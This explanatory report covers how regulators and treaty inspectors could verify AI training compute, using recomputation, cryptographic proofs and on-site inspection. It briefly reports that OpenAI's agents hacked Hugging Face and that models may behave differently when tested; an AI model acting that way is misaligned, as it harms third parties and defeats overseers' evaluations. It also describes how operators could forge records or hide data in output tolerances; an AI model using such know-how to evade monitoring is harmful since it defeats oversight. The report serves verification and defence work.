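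New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary. Developers therefore need to know roughly how much compute they used to tell whether the act applies to them. According to another law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and the largest must also publish safety protocols. A model that a developer never releases would therefore not require a transparency report. The act does not cover companies that only host other developers' models, so it does not require cloud providers to keep logs of the training runs they host.

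Illinois goes further by requiring large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

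Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* says that these audits verify compliance with the developer's own safety framework. If so, auditors would have a reason to examine training logs or compute records only where the framework contains a commitment that depends on them. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), mentions rules on auditors' access and on the retention of audit results, but no duty to log training runs or account for chip-hours.

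All three laws put their duties on the company that develops or provides the model. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 instead required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal links. It also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. The 10,000-chip site, with a peak of 10^19 operations per second, would have been at a tenth of the reporting threshold for clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

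## Checking a training record by recomputation

A verifier who holds commitments to a training log can test the log by repeating some of the training. If the recorded data, code and settings produce the recorded weights, the operator very probably did the training that the log describes. Most proposals of this kind build on Shavit's 2023 design, which links the fingerprints that chips sign to the records that developers keep.

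### Shavit's scheme

Inspectors read the hashes of weights that a random sample of chips has saved. Three steps then connect those hashes to the training records that the developer has committed to:

1. For each hash, the developer points to the training record that leads to those weights.
2. The two sides re-run parts of that record on a small cluster that both of them trust, and compare the resulting weights with the recorded ones.
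3. They check the record against the rule, for example by adding up the compute, searching the data or testing the finished model.

The developer has to keep records of small runs as well as large ones, because a hash from one chip doesn't show how large the run was.

Shavit gives four reasons for not repeating the whole training run. Repeating it would take as much compute as the original, the developer would not want to reveal its data and weights, and two runs of the same training diverge. The developer might also have written a false record that leads to the right weights.

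In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit estimates the staff needed to catch a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year out of a stock of ten million. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would take roughly ten times as many inspectors.

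### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Shavit borrowed the re-running step from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method for settling disputes over who owns a model. The trainer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings and a list of which data the model saw at each step. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, then picks some neighbouring pairs of copies. It trains from the first copy in each pair with the recorded data and accepts the record if the result is close enough to the second. A thief who has only the finished weights would not have the record of the steps in between.

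Later papers showed that people could construct false records that passed the original test. Shavit called the methods of the time heuristic, meaning that they stopped the attacks researchers had thought of but had not been proven to stop others.

The problem is harder under a treaty. A thief has nothing to gain from faking a record if that takes more compute than training a model from scratch, but a state might be willing to use twice the compute to get a forbidden model without being detected. The state also has the true record, because it did the training, and can use it to construct a false one.

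Shavit suggests some countermeasures. The verifier can require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so that an operator can't present the second half of a long run as a new, smaller one. Operators can also commit to their data and settings before training starts. They don't yet know which weights a chip will fingerprint, so they can't make up a training history to fit the fingerprint. Committing in advance works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

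*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a wider goal, proof-of-training-data, which means any procedure by which a trainer can convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. One of the paper's tools fixes the random seed in advance. Another relies on the tendency of a model to predict a passage unusually well for a while after training on it. A verifier can check whether a saved copy of the weights shows this effect on the data that the log lists just before that copy. If the operator trained on different data than the log lists, the effect should be missing.

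The second test needs only forward passes, so it takes less compute than retraining. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks in experiments, including all those known from the proof-of-learning literature. This is good evidence that the procedures catch known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would catch a new attack that a government designed in secret and first tested on its own copy of the procedures.

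*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model check the work by re-running segments of it. The provider divides the work into blocks and records hashes at the boundaries. The customer then re-runs some blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to see into. Each block depends only on the state at its boundaries, so many machines can check different blocks at once. A rival state probably wouldn't rely on such a processor, though a customer might.

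For large training runs, nobody has a finished replacement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review of these methods, still classifies proof-of-learning and related techniques as "requires R&D".

### How many segments to check

A segment is the stretch of training between two saved copies of the weights. Suppose a share f of the segments in a record are false, and the verifier picks one at random. The chance that it picked a genuine one is 1 − f. If it picks n segments independently, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

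P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the record, so 300 checks are as good for a run of a million segments as for one of ten thousand. It assumes that the verifier chooses the segments after the operator has committed to the record, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If a re-run exposes only half of the false segments, the verifier needs twice as many checks.

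The compute needed to re-run a segment depends on how finely the operator divided the record. The example run at the 10,000-chip site used 1,000 chips for 20 days and saved the weights once a day, so its record has 20 segments of 24,000 chip-hours each. A verifier with 100 chips would need ten days to re-run one segment. If one segment were false, checking five would have a one in four chance of finding it and would take 50 days.

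If the operator had saved the weights about every three minutes, the run would divide into 10,000 segments of 48 chip-hours each. The verifier could re-run 300 of them in six days on the same 100 chips, using 3% of the original run's chip-hours. But 10,000 copies of the weights at 20 gigabytes each take up 200 terabytes. The verifier also needs the optimiser's state to restart training, typically two more numbers per weight, which brings the total to at least 600 terabytes. The operator could instead keep only the daily copies, commit to hashes of the others and regenerate any copy the verifier asked for. That works only if re-running the training reproduces exactly the same weights.

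The number of segments an operator has to falsify depends on what it is hiding. If it invented the whole run, almost any check will expose it. If it slipped forbidden data into 0.1% of the segments, the verifier would have to recompute nearly a third of this run's segments to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

A run hidden among other work falls between these extremes. At 35% of peak, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 794,000 chip-hours, or 11% of the example site's monthly capacity. If the operator recorded those hours as chatbot work that never happened, a verifier who could check random chip-hours would need 26 checks for a 95% chance of detection. If the operator spread the run over a year, its share would fall to 0.9%, and the verifier would need about 330 checks.

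An operator could do better by exaggerating the chip-hours that genuine chatbot replies took, which Baker and colleagues call an inflated compute use attack. Each sampled reply passes because the recorded model really wrote it. The verifier therefore has to check how long the work takes as well as whether the answer is right, for example by timing the re-run on the same kind of chip. Even then, the operator could submit deliberately slow code.

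The verifier's task is easier if the operator cannot risk being caught. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, assumes such a "covert adversary", who will cheat only if the expected gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Even with small samples, the chance of detection grows over time. If 1% of the segments are false, 30 checks a month have a 26% chance of finding one in a given month and a 97% chance over a year.

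### Why a re-run does not match exactly

Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A chip that kept only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it would round 100.4 down twice. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that to 101. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences build up.

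One remedy is to accept recomputed results that are close enough to the record. AFTUNE does this, which lets it run on ordinary hardware without special software. Baker and colleagues report that in some of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the random variation between runs was small compared with the signs of cheating. But an operator that knows the tolerance also knows how far its training can depart from the record without failing the check.

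A tolerance matters for inference too, because an operator can hide data in it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the difference between a chatbot's actual output and the output that a re-run predicts as a possible channel for smuggling out the results of undeclared work. If a re-run left one bit of doubt about each token and a site produced a billion tokens a day, the operator could send out 125 megabytes a day hidden in ordinary replies. At that rate, sending out a model with 10 billion weights would take 160 days.

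The other remedy is to make the chips give the same answer every time. This looks achievable for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that nearly everything that affects the result stays fixed while a model is serving users: the chips, the software versions, the weights and the way the operator divides the model among chips. The exception is the batch size, the number of requests that the chips process together, which changes with demand. The operator could record the batch size so that the verifier can use the same one.

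Training is harder to repeat exactly. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by between 1.6% and 8.2% in tests on eight H100s. Larger models often require splitting individual calculations between chips, and the existing way of making that repeatable cuts the speed of the links between the chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre et al. propose writing new software to make these split calculations repeatable.

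Even with exact repeatability, chips sometimes make mistakes. Suppose one honest segment in a thousand fails its check because of a hardware fault in the original run. A verifier who checks 300 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and one who checks 3,000 has a 95% chance. Repeating the check wouldn't help, because the fault is already in the record. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system in advance to learn what typical false alarms look like, and to agree on how much the operator must reveal as suspicion grows. A single mismatch should probably lead to more sampling, and a second or third to an investigation.

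### Who owns the machine that re-runs the work

Re-running a segment requires the developer's weights, data and code, which are what the developer least wants a rival to see. To keep them secret, Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no connection to any network. The developer loads its files there, the cluster checks them against the earlier hashes and re-runs the chosen segments, and the verifier learns only whether the check passed.

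A company and its own government could probably agree on such a cluster. The United States and China would find it harder, since at least one of them would have to rely on chips it didn't make. Cankaya assumes that a country can't trust chips made abroad, even after inspection. By that standard, the United States couldn't trust the Nvidia chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes controlling the room that holds the checking machine, so that the two sides don't need to find a machine they both trust. In one version, the verifier brings its own machine, whose calculations it can trust, into a sealed room that the operator controls. The operator relies on the room to stop the machine from sending out anything except an agreed answer. If that answer is one yes or no per check, 300 checks reveal at most 300 bits, about 38 bytes.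 Nobody can steal a model that way, but over several years a rigged machine might leak a short description of a valuable training method.

The verifier's machine may also use different chips from the operator's. Baker and colleagues warn that the result of a large AI program depends on the hardware it ran on. A Chinese verifier using Huawei chips to reproduce what an American company had computed on Nvidia chips would have to rewrite code and accept looser matches.

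In another version, the operator re-runs the work on its own machine, inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The verifier has to make sure that the machine does the calculation there and doesn't receive the answers from outside. The operator has to be confident that the verifier hasn't hidden sensors in the walls.

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a check that would work even if only the operator trusts the machine. The verifier checks, without reading the code, that the site's work has a property they call compartmentalisation. Roughly, this means that the work breaks down into separate pieces, each of which the operator can reproduce from a fixed copy of the weights and code, a small input and a modest amount of computation. They argue that inference has this property naturally and that frontier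 training can't have it.

For a model with 10 billion weights, reproducing a reply to a million-token prompt takes about 3 megabytes of text and, at two operations per weight per token, about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. Reproducing the final weights of the example training run from the beginning takes 10 trillion tokens, ten million times as much input, and about 30 million times as much computation. The operator could present each training step as a separate piece, but each piece would then need the latest weights as input, and those take up 20 gigabytes, thousands of times more than the prompt.

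A verifier can therefore set limits that ordinary conversations fit within easily and frontier training far exceeds. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their tests while doing a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to evade them. It is less clear that this would hold near a strict limit such as 10^24 FLOP. Someone who trains only a small adapter has far less data to move at each step.

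A site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning would pass too. The limit on inputs would slow the delivery of updated weights from a hidden cluster, but it wouldn't stop the site from producing training data for a model elsewhere.

The choice between these methods and a cryptographic proof depends on what the verifier needs to know:

| Method | What the verifier can check | What the operator reveals | Main difficulty |
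|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run on the verifier's machine | A training record or an inference log | Everything to the machine, but only an agreed answer to people outside | Keeping the machine from leaking secrets |
| Compartmentalisation check on the operator's machine | Whether the site could be doing frontier training | Little beyond the size of each piece of work | Not designed to confirm a declared training run |
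| Cryptographic proof | Whatever claim the operator proves | Only that claim, and sometimes the model's design | Cost, particularly for training |

### FlashProve and proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a verifier confirm that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the private numbers in it. It would remove the need to agree on a machine or a sealed room. Such proofs are Cankaya's second choice, in case they become practical. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a verification workshop in May, says producing them has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference itself, but that researchers have been reducing the extra computation.

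Anthropic's FlashProve came out in November 2026. Its proof for a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove the same number of tokens.

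FlashProve increased the GPU time for a request 72-fold, and 94-fold at the heaviest load Anthropic tested, but a verifier could keep the total increase small by sampling. If the verifier asked for a proof of one request in 10,000, total GPU time would rise by about 0.7%. A chatbot that handled a million requests a day would then produce 100 proofs a day. If 1% of its replies came from an unapproved model, those proofs would have a 63% chance of exposing it on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

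FlashProve is far from ready for the chatbots people use. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with mixture-of-experts models (which activate just part of the network for each token) and hides a model's weights but not its design. Infobae reports that someone who measures how long the proofs take might also learn something about the weights.

The proof also covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas most chatbots use decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. An operator would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test with a weaker guarantee. The code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans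 to use it in Claude.

Above all, FlashProve covers inference, not training. It could help a regulator confirm that a company serves only approved models, which is one of the uses Anthropic suggests, but it can't show how those models were trained.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because the weights keep changing. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment to a model's weights covers roughly 16 million requests, but a training run produces new weights at every step. Partly for this reason, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of why such proofs take so much computation, treats inference, fine-tuning and training audits as separate problems.

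Proving a whole run would be impractical even at FlashProve's overhead. The example run of 480,000 chip-hours would take about 35 million chip-hours to prove, or nearly five months on all 10,000 of the site's chips. Baker and colleagues estimate a far higher overhead for training, about 500,000 times the original computation.

Researchers have made progress on fine-tuning, which is much smaller than a full training run. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step has its own proof, which includes fingerprints of the weights before and after. Each step's starting fingerprint must match the previous step's final one, and the system combines all the proofs into one. The combined proof also covers rules about which data the developer may use. Another system, VeriLoRA, covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it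 can prove one step on a 13-billion-weight model in about 250 seconds.

The most detailed proposal for full training runs is their own. Before training, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and a description of the model and procedure. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and devices on the network record the traffic between servers as independent evidence. When the auditor challenges a particular step, the developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a program that produces the proof.

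That program saves computation by checking a random sample of the numbers against the earlier hashes and recalculating only those, rather than repeating the whole step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that this reduces the computation by roughly five orders of magnitude. They use the same sampling rule. With 4,605 sampled entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of them is about 10^-20.

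The developer can also commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP. Each step's proof adds that step's compute to a running total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the maximum. This would give a verifier evidence that a declared run stayed under a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, without revealing the model or its training data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add roughly 2–10% to the developer's training costs. For a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of about $100 million, that is $2–10 million. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. Nobody has built the system at scale, and the cost for a large model is extrapolated from tests of individual parts.

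They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, which they say nobody has yet proved in zero knowledge for a network with even a million weights. They presumably mean proofs in the arithmetic that chips use, because the systems that prove fine-tuning of larger models first convert the numbers to a different format. If proving the backward pass is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

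The first version would also be limited to the main phase of training and to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training spread across several data centres. Several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, and reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of models' capabilities, so a treaty that relied on this version in 2029 might cover a kind of run that few developers still do. For the next few years, re-running sampled segments in a sealed room is a more promising way to check training, though proofs may become practical for inference much sooner.

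### What a passed check shows

Suppose the verifier re-runs 300 segments of the example run and all of them match. If even 1% of the record were false, the verifier would have had about a 95% chance of catching it. The verifier can conclude that the declared run happened as recorded, with the declared data, code and weights. The record adds up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the run also complied if the limit was 10^24 FLOP.

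Recomputation can't show that the operator did no other training. Shavit notes that a company voluntarily publishing hashes of its training records could include its legal runs and omit the others. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer would need full compute accounting, with verified evidence for every workload, to show that it had trained no model above a limit.

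The example run used only 1,000 of the site's 10,000 chips. At the same 35% of peak, the other 9,000 could have trained a forbidden model with more than 10^24 FLOP in less than four days, and every segment of the declared run would still have matched.

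## On-site inspection of training records

An inspector inside the example data centre could ask what the other 9,000 chips had been doing. A verifier reading logs from abroad could ask too, but would have to rely on whatever files the operator sent back. Someone on the premises can check the answer in several ways:

- Compare the training log with the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips and keeps its own list of what ran where. If the log gives 1,000 chips for the March run and the scheduler gives 1,500, the operator has to explain the other 500.
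- Pick a rack without warning and see what is running on it.
- Read the training code and confirm that the machines are running the version in the log.
- Test the saved weights, for example to see whether the model is far better than a run of the declared size should produce.
- Question engineers and technicians separately. Someone may remember a run that nobody logged.

Spot checks can be small. If 500 of the 10,000 chips were secretly training a model, an inspector who checked 59 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an operator can pause a job in minutes, so an inspector who can't reach the machines before anyone reacts has to depend on records.

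Location checks show that the chips are in the building, but not what they compute. On-site inspection seems to close this gap, because training records show what the chips computed and the inspector can compare the records with the machines. This works if the records are complete, the inspectors understand them, visits are frequent enough and the operator lets the inspectors in.

### What inspectors would check

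*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training or forbidden data centres. Three of them require the inspected country's permission: visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers.

At a data centre, inspectors would match serial numbers against the declared inventory, calculate the chips' total speed, check for tampering and read the records of large training runs. At a developer's offices, they would review code, check that the company had carried out the required safety tests and interview key staff. Visits could be periodic, continuous or short-notice challenge inspections like those under the chemical weapons treaty.

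Wasil and colleagues say that data centre inspections would probably need chips with built-in activity logs to catch forbidden training. Without such logs, inspectors would mostly read records that the operator controls. The paper's list of evasion techniques includes doctoring those records, hiding hardware and moving the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

Later work is more specific about what inspectors need. Baker and colleagues' four claims, described earlier, are what an inspector would need to establish from the records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide an outside evaluator's access into the model itself, information about it and time, and warn that evaluators often get too little of all three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and a treaty that did the same would invite disputes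 at every inspection.

### Are the records complete?

The best recent evidence comes from an investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, then sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

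OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily, and they later praised the access it eventually gave them. If a cooperative company's first set of records had gaps, a verifier should expect gaps from an operator with something to hide. The researchers also had an easier task than a treaty inspector would. According to METR (2026), they focused on a known incident and mostly on one week, 7 to 13 July. An inspector looking for a secret training run wouldn't know which week to ask about, or whether a run had happened.

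An inspector can use location evidence, such as a chip register, to determine how many chips the training records have to cover. For example, an operator could keep a forbidden job out of the scheduler by disconnecting 500 chips from it and running them separately. The scheduler would then list 9,500 chips and the register 10,000, and the inspector could ask to see the missing racks.

An operator could instead leave all 10,000 chips on the scheduler and label the forbidden job as chatbot service. The inspector would then have to compare records that different people keep for different purposes, such as billing data, storage logs and technicians' shift schedules. Any one of these is easy to falsify, but keeping all the false records consistent takes more people, any of whom may reveal the deception.

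### Do the inspectors understand them?

Suppose the site runs 5,000 jobs a month and an inspector needs an hour to understand each one. Six inspectors working 160 hours each could review 960 jobs, or 19%.

Inspectors could probably find a forbidden run without checking every job. If the operator did a run of 10^24 FLOP as one job, the inspectors would find it by starting with the largest jobs. If the operator split it into 80 smaller jobs, a random sample of 960 jobs would almost certainly include some of them.

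Recognising the job as forbidden is harder. An operator could describe it as a hardware test or as routine work on an approved model, and the code might look plausible. Inspectors would need people who have trained large models, and most of those people probably work, or used to work, for the companies under inspection.

Testing the saved weights can help, but the methods are immature. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. An inspector can be fairly confident about simple facts, such as the number of weights and whether they match an earlier commitment. A surprisingly high test score would justify more questions, but wouldn't prove that the operator had used more compute than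 it declared.

Inspection also depends on staffing. Six METR researchers now work inside Anthropic, under terms described below. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company because of the volume of documents that employee-level access brings. He is right about a general safety review, but checking one compute limit is a narrower job that six people with good sampling rules might manage at one site.

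### How often do inspectors need to come?

If visits come at random times, the chance that at least one falls during a forbidden run is:

P = 1 − e^(−r × T)

Here r is the average number of visits per day and T is the length of the run in days. The table applies this to the example site's 3.3-day run to 10^24 FLOP and its 33-day run to 10^25 FLOP.

| Surprise visits to the site each year | Chance of a visit during a 3.3-day run | Chance of a visit during a 33-day run |
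|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 80% |
| 52 | 38% | 99% |
| 250 | 90% | Nearly 100% |

The first row assumes 18 inspections a year, the number that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side. Each country had to divide its 18 inspections among all of the other country's bases. Even using all 18 on one data centre would miss most training runs just above 10^24 FLOP.

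An inspector doesn't have to visit during a training run if the records survive. Someone who comes in June can read the scheduler's job list for March, and a quarterly visit may be enough if the operator has sent a commitment every day. Frequent visits mainly help when the operator never made the records or has deleted them.

Inspectors could instead stay on site permanently. An earlier US-Russian treaty, START I, provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least four people. That is affordable for a few very large data centres, but probably not for every site with a few hundred chips.

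### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to employees'. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord promising to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but it didn't specify how the reviews should work.

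These arrangements assess safety rather than compliance with a training limit, but they are the closest existing equivalent to inspectors reading a frontier developer's internal records.

The terms for outside reviewers have improved quickly. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on the open model gpt-oss-120b, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. METR (2025) also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, for which Anthropic supplied unredacted documents, answered METR's questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

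On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does a narrow review and needs approval to publish.

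OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A topic agreed in advance for each evaluator |
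| Access | Internal tools and conversations, much as for Anthropic's risk staff | Selected saved weights, code, data, monitoring records and staff, depending on the topic |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material outside the agreed scope, and the company's internal messages on Slack |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
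| Duration | No end date announced | Short pilots: four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

Even under Anthropic's terms, a compute inspector would face two problems. The first method of calculating training compute needs the number of weights that a model uses for each token. If Anthropic counts that number as architecture, an inspector would have to work from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation, with the errors described earlier. The ban on customer data is the bigger problem, because inference accounts for 80% of the example site's chip-hours, and an inspector who can't see any prompts or replies would have little way to confirm that the chatbot work happened.

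OpenAI's terms are less suited to finding hidden work. METR's first assessment there covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it can't use the assessment to investigate what else the chips were training. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Access also depends on the companies' goodwill. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. METR and Redwood said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, their Hugging Face report left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk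 of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their editing.

Money can weaken an evaluator's independence too. Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A treaty inspectorate with its own budget and a legal right of entry would avoid both problems, but two governments would have to agree to create it.

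### What governments can already inspect

Poe Zhao, an analyst of China's technology industry, told The Indian Express that China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. Evaluators in the United States lack this legal power. The Chinese measures also set rules for handling data before training and for labelling it.

This power covers some of the records that an inspector enforcing a training ban would want. But it applies to companies that offer an AI service to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the training run. A developer that trained a model above a FLOP limit but kept it for internal use would apparently fall outside the measures. Zhao says that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. A newer Chinese framework asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is guidance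 and does not give independent evaluators a right to continuing access.

In the United States, an auditor could complete one of the Commerce Department's planned audits of Nvidia chips overseas without opening a training log.

Domestic inspections wouldn't reassure a rival either. Beijing would be as sceptical of an evaluator Anthropic chose as Washington would be of a Chinese regulator.

### Precedents between rival states

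Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on past cooperation to examine how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that works on international AI safety, published the paper on 24 November. It describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Inspecting training records would presumably fall under the first, and the cryptographic proofs discussed in the previous section under the second. Shih and colleagues want governance goals turned into concrete, checkable claims. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

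The older arms control agreements that Wasil and colleagues describe are encouraging about visits but less so about reading secrets:

- Under New START, inspectors counted warheads on missiles and nuclear weapons on bombers, and confirmed that the other side had converted or destroyed weapons. They were checking objects.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts numbered seals on nuclear material and examines them for tampering. Its inspectors also examine plants' accounts of the material they hold.
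- Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tour a chemical plant, agree an inspection plan, examine the equipment and review the plant's records.

Of these precedents, chemical inspections are the most similar to inspecting training records. But the inspectors work for an international organisation, and they need to know what a plant makes and in what quantity, which reveals much less than the code and data behind a frontier model. None of these precedents gave a rival government's inspectors free access to the designs of a country's most valuable technology.

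Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns over intent, access, verification and security could disrupt the new US-China talks on AI. It would therefore make sense to start with an inspection that reveals little, such as comparing chip counts with scheduler totals, and to open code and data only if the figures don't match. Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest giving inspectors only enough access to confirm that no forbidden run is taking place, without showing them exactly what each task is.

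### Keeping the operator's secrets

Inspectors can leak secrets even if they aren't allowed to copy files. They can't memorise a model's weights, but an experienced engineer can remember a new training method after reading a page about it.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic monitoring for unusual access to data, escalation of alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and security tests at least once a year. Such measures protect files and accounts better than ideas.

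Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed two ways to keep embedded evaluators from leaking information: having company employees observe them and barring them from working at two companies at once. The ban on working at two companies is reasonable, although it would shrink an already small pool of experts. Having employees observe evaluators would undermine the inspection, because staff are unlikely to speak freely in front of a colleague who may report to management.

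Companies may also redact information that they regard as crucial intellectual property but that an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Anthropic's terms deal with this fairly well. METR may publicly say that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Treaty inspectors could use the same rule to report that an operator had refused to show them something.

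### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows about a forbidden run can tell a verifier where to look, even if the operator kept no logs. Wasil and colleagues recommend legal protection, secure and anonymous channels, and payment for information that proves true. They base this on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million.

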